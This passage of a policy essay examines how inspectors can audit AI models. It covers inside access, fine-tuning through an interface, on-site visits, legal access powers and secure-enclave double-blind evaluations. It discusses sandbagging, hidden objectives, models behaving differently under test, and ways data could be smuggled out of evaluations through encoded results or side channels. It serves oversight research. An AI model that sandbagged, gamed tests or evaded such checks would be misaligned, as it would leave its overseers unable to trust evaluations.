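### Whether inside access makes audits better

Casper and colleagues first argued that query-only access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Access to the model's internals makes it more efficient to search for failures and can help explain them.

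While lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input-output audits. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated, but their own opposing case rested on a review of existing techniques. They didn't run the same audit at different levels of access.

Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 contest in which auditors who had a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Because the successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, the contest can't show how much the weights contributed.

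Goyal and colleagues varied access more systematically. Besides the swapped answers, they tested whether an auditor could tell when four open language models were lying. An auditor that had 3,000 example conversations but couldn't see the activations scored 0.90 on the same scale. With one layer of activations, it scored 0.92 after 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a developer might be able to reveal one layer and withhold the rest without weakening the audit much.

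Those scores were for the kind of lie in the auditor's training examples. On unfamiliar kinds, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, seeing the activations made detection worse. The auditor had probably learned details specific to the lies it was trained on. An inspector looking for a kind of deception that nobody has catalogued would face the same problem.

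Access to a model's internals hardly matters for some audits. Goyal and colleagues also had auditors estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates, but access to the internals usually helped little. That makes sense, because the quantity being estimated is a difference between average outputs.

In two other experiments from 2026, queries worked better than tools that use the model's internals. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an automated investigator various tools to find them. It succeeded most often with query-based tools for which a second model generated varied prompts, and less often with tools that read or altered the activations. One successful technique was prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer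 and the model continues it, so the query interface needs to allow this.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) studied 108 poisoned models, each of which had biased examples of one task in its further training. Researchers tried to identify that task from 141 candidates, and comparing the models' internal states worked no better than their simpler method. But the simpler method used next-token probabilities and a copy of the model from before the poisoning. A developer doesn't have to give its customers either of these, so the auditor in this experiment had more access than a typical query-only inspector.

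On this evidence, Casper and colleagues were right that some faults are invisible from outside, but that doesn't mean an auditor with more access always does better. Activations help most when the evidence is missing from the model's answer, as with a swapped yes or no. Dangerous abilities do appear in the answers once someone brings them out, so an inspector looking for them may learn more by retraining the model than by reading its internals.

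### Retraining without receiving the weights

An inspector can retrain a model while it stays on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues include this in a middle level of access, between plain queries and full access to the internals. Hurel and colleagues add access to the model's raw reasoning, the unedited text it writes before answering. Retraining, raw reasoning and a version of the model without refusal training would together let an inspector address much of what ordinary queries miss.

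To fine-tune a model through an interface, the inspector uploads a file of example prompts and answers. The developer's servers train a separate copy of the model on these examples and let the inspector query that copy. The inspector then runs the same tasks as before and compares the scores. The developer can delete the altered copy afterwards, and the inspector never receives the weights.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* provides the best evidence that this can work. The blue team had trouble telling which models were underperforming on purpose, but training on a single correct demonstration of the relevant kind of task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. An inspector may therefore be able to measure what a model can do without knowing whether it was sandbagging. A jump in score after training was less reliable as proof of sandbagging, because honest models can also improve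 with training.

The method needs a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended tasks. An inspector can easily supply a solved mathematics problem, but there may be no known correct answer to a question about designing a new pathogen. Even if an inspector had one, they would have good reason not to upload it to a company's servers, where the developer could read it.

Some developers already give government testers more than ordinary query access. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

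Developers have reasons to restrict access at this middle level. Raw reasoning is as valuable to a rival, who can train a model on it, as it is to an inspector. The NSA, CISA and FBI list extracting it among the Chinese companies' advanced tactics, and Interconnects suggests that Google probably hid the reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation.

Giving inspectors token probabilities involves a similar trade-off. If a model gives the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts, an inspector who sees only the chosen answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities needs only one attempt. But detailed probabilities also helped expose models to the attack by Carlini and colleagues.

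Even so, fine-tuning through an interface is a counterexample to the argument's fourth premise, that whoever can examine the weights can copy them. The inspector can change the weights and observe the effect without getting a copy. But the inspector depends on the developer to run the training, much as a warhead inspector depends on a host that supplies the measuring device. A developer that wanted to hide one of its model's abilities could run the inspector's training job on an older, weaker model and send back that model's answers.

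## Inspectors on the developer's premises

An inspector who visits the developer can watch the retraining job start, instead of waiting for answers that may have come from another model. IAEA staff can similarly read sensitive design documents on the state's premises. For AI, the inspector would study the weights where they are kept and leave with only the findings.

Meta's experience with LLaMA is a good reason to avoid handing out copies. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure because Meta never meant to publish it.

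### What happens during a visit

When Hurel and colleagues published their report in May 2026, there was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to leading models. Based on the precautions they recommend, a visit might go like this:

1. The developer screens the inspectors and checks their organisation's security. Both sides sign an agreement on the questions to answer, the level of access and the end date.
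2. The inspectors work in the developer's building on the developer's computers. Their logins expire automatically.
3. They submit the test software they want to use. The developer's security staff check it and install it on a system that can reach the model but not the internet.
4. The inspectors run their tests while the system logs every command.
5. If they want to take a file away, the developer's staff read it first.
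6. The inspectors write a report, and the developer may remove confidential passages before publication.

In October 2026 Anthropic brought in six employees of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading AI models. Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

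Reviewing outgoing files limits what the inspectors can take home. The 10,000 answers in the earlier example come to about 7.5 million words, which would take 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer could check a table of 200 success rates in a few minutes.

Activations are bulkier still. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 16,000 numbers of two bytes for every token:

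**100 × 16,000 × 2 = 3.2 million bytes per token**

A million tokens would produce 3.2 terabytes of activations, more than the one terabyte that a trillion one-byte weights take up. Nobody could check that much data by eye, so the inspectors have to analyze it on site and take away only the results.

Using the developer's machines helps keep the weights in the building, but it also exposes the inspectors' work. The developer could read the test questions and train its next model to pass the test. If a government's questions about nerve agents are classified, its inspectors may be unable to load them onto the developer's machines. The inspectors also have to trust that the computer is running the model named on its screen. Watching an engineer start the job makes it riskier for the developer to substitute another model, but doesn't rule it out.

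### What inspectors gain by going inside

An inspector with access to the activations could check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The inspector would look for an internal pattern that appears during tests but not during ordinary use, then suppress it and run the test again. If the model's behaviour gets worse, the first result was probably misleading, but if nothing changes, the inspector may have picked the wrong pattern.

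On site, inspectors can also retrain a model in ways that a developer's public interface doesn't offer, and can compare versions saved at different points in training. If an ability appears suddenly between two versions, they can ask what the developer changed.

Some of the most important models to inspect may be ones customers never see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was studying the risk from AI agents used inside these companies, and tests of the public models could have missed that risk.

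Documents can be as useful to inspectors as the model. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

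METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Querying a public model would not have revealed how close Anthropic's own estimate was to 2.

### What could leave with the inspectors

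Managed access at a centrifuge plant works by hiding the secret parts, for example with a panel over a bearing, while inspectors examine the pipes. Inspectors can't study a model's weights if the developer covers them. The developer can hold back some of the model, since the activations from a single layer are sometimes nearly as informative as those from every layer, but mostly it has to control what the inspectors take away.

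For the weights, this control can be quite strong. Someone who memorised one weight every second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to learn a trillion of them. Notes aren't much faster. A dishonest inspector could try to hide data in an approved file, for example by replacing the last four digits of each score in a table of 10,000 scores. Four digits can carry about 13.3 bits:

**10,000 × 13.3 ÷ 8 ≈ 16,600 bytes**

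Smuggling out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 60 million tables, and the developer could prevent it by rounding the scores.

But 16,600 bytes is enough for several pages of text, so the same trick could carry a training recipe. An inspector could also remember the recipe. Inspectors who spend months in a developer's offices will learn things that the developer can't take back by reviewing files, so it has to rely on vetting, contracts and the inspectors' good character.

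The risk to the weights is greater if an inspector colludes with an employee. An employee who can already copy the file might use an inspector to carry the copy out, though they wouldn't need one. Searching visitors' bags, banning personal devices, and requiring two people to approve any copy would help.

The risk that inspectors will steal the weights should be compared with the risk from people who already have access. If 200 employees can reach the weights and each is equally likely to steal them, adding six equally trustworthy inspectors raises the risk of theft by about 3 percent. Developers already have reason to worry about their own staff. Hurel and colleagues recount that in 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

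The inspectors' tools are another weak point. A thief who slipped malicious code into an evaluator's test software could have the evaluator install it next to the weights. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either case, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Such incidents would have been far more alarming if METR had been storing unreleased weights on its own servers.

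### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. The project, which Google supported, covers private evaluators testing closed models but not government regulators.

The report uses three levels of access from Charnock and colleagues. At the first, evaluators send queries and get basic documentation. At the second, they may also see token probabilities, raw reasoning and some activations, and can fine-tune the model. At the third, they get everything, including the weights, gradients, training data and internal security documents.

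The matrix rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. "Rebuilding" means learning enough about how a model was made to produce a similar one, and "tampering" means altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor. "Lingering access" is access that continues after the agreed period.

| Access to | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Safety bypass | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Lingering access |
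|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
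| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without this access, "medium" that the access helps significantly, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. The ratings don't estimate how likely an evaluator is to attack. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and based them on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion because there is little public data on what has gone wrong during evaluations.

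Even so, the matrix includes a danger that the argument about copying leaves out. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to *change* a model the riskiest kind of access, because a malicious evaluator could leave a backdoor that affects all later users. The developer can avoid this by letting inspectors alter only a separate copy, as in fine-tuning through an interface. The matrix also rates test results "high" for accidental exposure, so even an inspector who takes away only findings can leak something harmful, such as a list of the model's known weaknesses.

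Some details are less convincing. Hurel and colleagues call queries and test results the lowest-risk kinds of access, but each has at least one "high" rating in the matrix, while access to settings has none. Their list of protective measures has no separate entry for tampering, although it recommends isolated systems for fine-tuning.

The recommended safeguards against theft are enclaves (protected areas inside a processor), systems that block exports, logs of each session and background checks on staff. Hardware security keys, passwords that expire and a checklist for the end of the visit are meant to deal with stolen logins and access that outlasts the visit. Evaluators would have to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within an agreed number of hours. The developer is responsible for all the technical measures, and both sides share nearly all the rest.

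Their wider recommendations are to agree on common names for the levels of access, share information about security incidents and update the ratings as evidence comes in. They also want evaluators to request only the access needed to answer a particular question. This is close to the IAEA's rule of minimum information, but it is harder to apply to AI because an inspector who wants to know whether a model is hiding something can't always say in advance which part of it will contain the answer.

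### What inspectors have been allowed to do

Government institutes have mostly worked through voluntary agreements. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under such agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including searching for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems.

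AISI says its joint work with CAISI on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems was meant to help governments understand the risks and help the companies fix weaknesses. Developers have a reason to cooperate because they get free advice from security specialists. But giving that advice makes the institutes partly consultants to the companies they examine, whereas nuclear inspectors aren't there to improve the operator's plant.

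METR has gained access to Anthropic in stages. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, relied partly on documents. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. The pilot with four companies added access to internal models. Since October, METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic.

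METR could publish less of its evidence as it learned more. In its report on the four-company pilot, METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

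This arrangement is close to the ideal, in which an inspector leaves with only findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends it on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public their conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that this leaves the public relying on "opaque judgment". Cotra thinks outside auditing is valuable, but argues that it can't yet work like ordinary auditing because the science of losing control of AI is too young. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

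The nuclear comparison supports Cotra's objection. When the IAEA reports 3 kg of uranium-235 missing, with a standard error of 3 kg, outsiders can understand and accept the figure without seeing the plant's accounts, because the method of weighing and sampling is public. METR's evidence, by contrast, often had several plausible interpretations, and staff at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they can't see most of it.

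Publishing everything would defeat the purpose of inspecting in private, but a second team of evaluators could examine the same evidence on site and write its own report before seeing the first. If the two teams disagreed, the public would at least learn how much the findings depended on judgement.

### Who can demand access

In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance with the law if the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide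 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 78 in turn requires officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, Article 78 took effect in August 2025 and Article 92 in August 2026.

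These rules are similar to the IAEA's but also cover deletion, which matters for files that are easy to copy. They have the same weakness when applied to AI, because nobody can prove that an official has deleted the last copy of a file. The Commission could avoid this problem by using its powers on the developer's premises.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. As Hurel and colleagues note, the code doesn't define how much is enough.

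California relies more on disclosure. Its 2025 law SB 53 leaves it to companies to design their own ways of managing risk and publish evidence about them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as a critical first step, because lawmakers need evidence before they can write better rules. But it says California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

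The US federal government had no published rules for such tests in early September 2026. In August, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models, but it still hadn't released the text as of September 10, CBS News reported. Developers can't be held to terms that the public hasn't seen, and outside experts can't judge whether the tests are any good.

Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and that it is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors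 or evaluators.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and METR's team arrived the following month. Amodei wants the law to require such embedded evaluators, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* included them among five principles for legislation.

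Permanent evaluators have an advantage over visitors because a visit can miss a dangerous training run that starts the following week, and a company can prepare for a scheduled visit. Amodei compares permanent evaluators to government bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would normally have to step aside from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

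The criticism about authority is the most serious for the banking comparison. A company that invited an evaluator can end the arrangement after a bad report, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A law could fix that by making access compulsory and letting someone other than the company choose the evaluators. Social ties would be harder to fix, because the people best able to judge leading models have often worked with the people who build them. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but neither rule excludes close friends of its staff.

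### Who the inspector works for

A national agency has some advantages over a private evaluator. Its staff can hold security clearances, can be prosecuted for leaking secrets, and aren't paid by the company. But a government may also want to use what its inspectors find. If inspectors learn that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, their government's intelligence agencies may ask for the model rather than for better safeguards. A foreign developer would have even more reason to worry about this, although AISI's work with American companies shows that such arrangements can work between allies.

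A private evaluator relies on a contract to protect the weights because it has no army or intelligence service. A contract deters a careless or greedy employee much better than it deters a spy. A small nonprofit must also defend against the same state hackers as the developer, with far less money. That weaker defense is the best argument for keeping evaluators on the developer's machines, even if everyone trusts them completely.

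Secrets are hardest to protect when an international inspection team includes nationals of a rival state. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous models and sent inspectors to each other's developers, each government would have to assume that the other's inspectors would report everything they learned. A promise to keep secrets would therefore be worth little. Warhead inspections raise the same problem, and the solution there was to never let inspectors see the design.

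On-site rules would probably keep a Chinese inspector from walking out with an American company's weights, as long as the company searched bags and controlled its files. But the inspector could still remember how the model was trained, and for two countries competing to build better models, that could be a more valuable secret than the weights.

Excluding the rival's nationals would protect the host, and the IAEA's standard agreement already lets a state object to individual inspectors. But the rival would then have to trust a report by inspectors it didn't choose about evidence it couldn't see. The two countries could agree on inspectors from neutral states, if they could find enough people who understood leading models and had no ties to either side.

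An inspector's nationality can matter even when they only query a model. Under the US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, an international inspector would have needed the American government's permission to send a single prompt.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because what a state reveals to prove its compliance may make it less secure. They judge that rules on computing in data centres can't yet be verified, but probably could be after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would need special verification hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre, checked by both countries, to run the tests without revealing the secrets to either side's inspectors.

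## Running tests inside sealed hardware

Two countries that distrusted each other's inspectors could run tests on a computer that neither could look into. It would have to hide the developer's weights from the inspectors and the inspectors' questions from the developer. Chipmakers already sell processors designed for this kind of secrecy, and evaluators used them to test AI models in two pilots, in 2024 and 2026.

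### Why inspectors hide their questions

A test measures a model's ability fairly only if the model hasn't already seen the questions. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a certain kind of problem, and an evaluator gives it 200 of them. If 50 of those problems were in its training data and it learned the answers, its score is:

**(50 + 0.6 × 150) ÷ 200 = 70 percent**

In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer would prefer a low score. If it trained the model to fail the same 50 problems, the score would drop to 45 percent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats such deliberate underperformance as a particularly important reason to keep tests secret.

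Test questions also leak by accident, since developers train on huge amounts of text and may not notice a test in it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models they examined.

A developer may be able to cheat on a test even if it knows only the method. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully only during the test. An AI developer would have little need for such software, because it usually knows when an evaluator is running tests.

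Some test questions are dangerous to disclose. To find out whether a model understands a classified weapon design, a government might have to describe part of the design in the question. A developer can promise not to record what evaluators send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify that the developer kept the promise.

Hiding the questions can weaken the tests, because the developer often knows best how to test its own model. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read the final report of an early audit by METR, then called ARC, and realised they could have helped find more if they had known the auditors' approach. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators instead.

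### How a processor keeps secrets from its owner

On an ordinary computer, anyone with administrator rights can read everything in memory. Encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent over a network, but the computer has to decrypt the file to calculate with it. Cryptographers have invented ways to calculate on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes these as too immature to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

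An enclave decrypts data only inside a protected part of the hardware. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to main memory, so the administrator sees only scrambled data. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops. Large models run on graphics chips, so these need a protected mode too. Nvidia's H100 was the first to have one.

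This secrecy fails if the program inside the enclave covertly sends the questions to the developer. Both sides need to know exactly which program is running, which is the purpose of attestation.

As the enclave loads its software, the chip computes a "hash" of each layer, from the firmware up to the application. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. The chip then digitally signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers built in at the factory. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The manufacturer publishes certificates confirming which public keys belong to genuine chips.

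An inspector can therefore confirm remotely that a genuine chip signed the list of hashes, and check whether they match those of the program the two sides agreed on. The inspector also sends a new random number for the chip to include in its signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old report from when the machine was running the agreed program.

The hashes are useful only if the inspector knows which program they belong to. Ideally, the source code is public, and everyone who compiles it gets an identical file with the same hash. Trask and colleagues note that a single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and getting a different hash.

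Confidential inference means running a model for users inside an enclave. It can protect users' messages from the company that runs the machines, and a model's weights from a cloud company that hosts it. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes that RAND strongly recommends this kind of hardware for models that need either of RAND's top two security levels.

Apple, Google and Meta already run commercial versions of this technology, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes Microsoft's version, which has a public policy that users can check, listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. A private chat service has to protect users from a company that has promised them privacy, but an inspection also has to work when one side is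 trying to cheat.

### A test from start to finish

Based on the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, an inspection might go like this:

1. The developer and the inspector agree on the test and on who will receive the results. They can exchange mock-ups, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one, so each can write code that works with the other's.
2. One side rents or supplies the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
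3. Each side requests an attestation and checks the signature and the hashes.
4. Each side reads the code that will handle its secrets, and approves it.
5. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the inspector sends in the encrypted questions.
6. The enclave decrypts both and runs the model on the questions.
7. The agreed results go to the agreed recipient. The enclave shuts down and erases everything else.

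Trask and colleagues explain that the company running the machine could break the secrecy by colluding with the chip's manufacturer, so users have to believe that the two would gain too little from it.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as the first practical test of an H100 enclave for AI evaluation between two organisations.

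It used only public material. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's weights, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and OpenMined's PySyft software handled the mock-ups, approvals and transfers.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 percent of the total. People spent the rest working out and approving the computation. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a much less precise figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation.

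The pilot showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and have the hardware enforce the agreement. It used only five questions and a tiny model, so it couldn't show much about performance. The arrangement also exposed the model's architecture to the institute, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model, and it let Anthropic see the institute's testing code, though not its data.

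### Testing Gemini with hidden prompts

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the second pilot, which involved real secrets. It called the pilot the world's first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the evaluation to an exam in which the student can't see the questions in advance.

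The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

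Trask and colleagues ran AVERI's test on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, attached to an Intel processor in Google's own cloud. They didn't publish the scores, the number of prompts, the running time or the cost. They put the slowdown at under 5 percent, or at most about half an hour on a ten-hour test, but they took that figure from Nvidia and didn't report measuring it. All of them belong to organisations that took part.

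The main achievement was to keep AVERI's prompts hidden from Google, as the enclave was meant to do. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a commercial product, so AVERI could have queried it through Google's ordinary interface without endangering the weights, but Google would have seen the prompts.

An enclave could be more valuable for inside access, because it might prevent the copying that Casper and colleagues assumed would not happen in their "de facto white-box" category. Both pilots sent the model questions and collected its answers without trying inside access, so they are only weak evidence against the argument's fourth premise, that whoever can examine the weights can copy them.

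Larger models will also be harder to test. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of these chips, and the enclave would have to cover the connections between them. Trask and colleagues list such clusters as their next step.

### What could leak through the results

An enclave does the same job as the information barrier in a warhead inspection, so the developer must be able to certify it and the inspector must be able to authenticate it.

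The results are a weak point for the developer, because a program that could read the weights might hide some of them in its output. Rounded scores, like the tables that inspectors take away from a visit, leave almost no room for this. But if each test's output includes the full text of 10,000 answers, 25,000 tests would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model.

The developer can prevent this by reading the inspector's program before approving it, or by giving the program access only to the model's answers. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them, so it received much more than a score. That did little harm because the model was already on sale. With an unreleased model, the developer would have reason to insist that a program inside the enclave grade the answers and release only the totals.

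Code review is difficult when the code is secret too. An inspector may not want to reveal how a test works, and a developer won't want to publish the software that runs its best model. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A program would then confirm that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data over a network.

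That seems a reasonable way to stop a hidden program from contacting the outside world. But the program could still use permitted arithmetic to hide secrets in its permitted output, so the developer would also have to limit the size of the results.

Google's software couldn't meet even this standard. It contained proprietary operations, and replacing them with public ones would have been too much work for the project. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code that handled its prompts. In 2024, the evaluators could see the code, but they could also see the architecture. So far, no pilot has both hidden a model's design and let the inspector check everything that might copy the prompts.

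The developer also has to guard the key that decrypts the weights. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights stay encrypted in storage, and a key manager releases the key only to an enclave with the right attestation. Anyone who can edit the key manager's rules, including a thief who takes over an administrator's account, can decrypt the model. The rules must also exclude retired versions of the enclave's software, or an attacker could run an old version with a known flaw and have the key released to it.

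### Questions nobody planned

Approving code in advance works well for a fixed list of questions but less well for an investigation, in which inspectors choose each test based on earlier results. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, an inspector who revised the program 20 times would spend about nine hours getting approvals. Practice and better software would reduce that time, but Trask and colleagues still found in 2026 that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

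Approval also gives the developer a veto. Beers and Toner note that model owners had the right to refuse any research question in all of OpenMined's deployments up to that point. They suggest that laws could compel owners to accept important questions.

The developer could approve a general tool once and let the inspector use it freely. A chat program inside the enclave could accept any prompt, and a retraining program could accept any set of examples. The developer would control how much text came out without seeing what the inspector asked. This approach would work less well for research on activations, because the inspector often has to write new code to follow up a finding, and that code would handle some of the developer's most sensitive data.

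Tests of hacking skills pose a different problem, because a model often needs tools and a network of practice computers, all of which would have to run inside the sealed area or connect to it through an approved channel. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help here, because a model that tampered with its own test environment would change the hash and halt the machine. But they also say that the processor takes the hashes as the software loads, and that someone who could log in afterwards could change the code. Detecting tampering by a model during the test would require repeated measurements.

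### Who has the machine

Enclaves hide the contents of a computation, but not how long it takes, how much power it uses or how long its messages are. Information can leak through these traces, which are called side channels. For example, if a model usually refuses in 20 words but explains in 500, someone watching the encrypted traffic could guess which questions it refused. Padding every answer to the same length would hide this but waste some capacity. According to the paper on the 2024 pilot, large clusters add another risk, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design.

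Researchers have found flaws of this kind in several generations of processors, and manufacturers have fixed many of them. Neither side can know how many remain. One advantage of inspections is that an evaluation that runs for a day gives an attacker much less to observe than a commercial service that runs all year.

Physical access makes attacks easier. Someone who can open the machine may be able to read its memory directly or disturb the chip until it makes an error they can exploit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks of any such system, and RAND requires protection against them at its highest security levels.

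For most tests, there is good reason to leave the machine with the developer. An attack could expose the weights if the inspector keeps it, and nobody can undo that, whereas an attack by the developer could expose the questions, which the inspector can usually replace. Classified questions are an exception and might require a site that the two sides guard together.

### Whether the inspector can trust the chip

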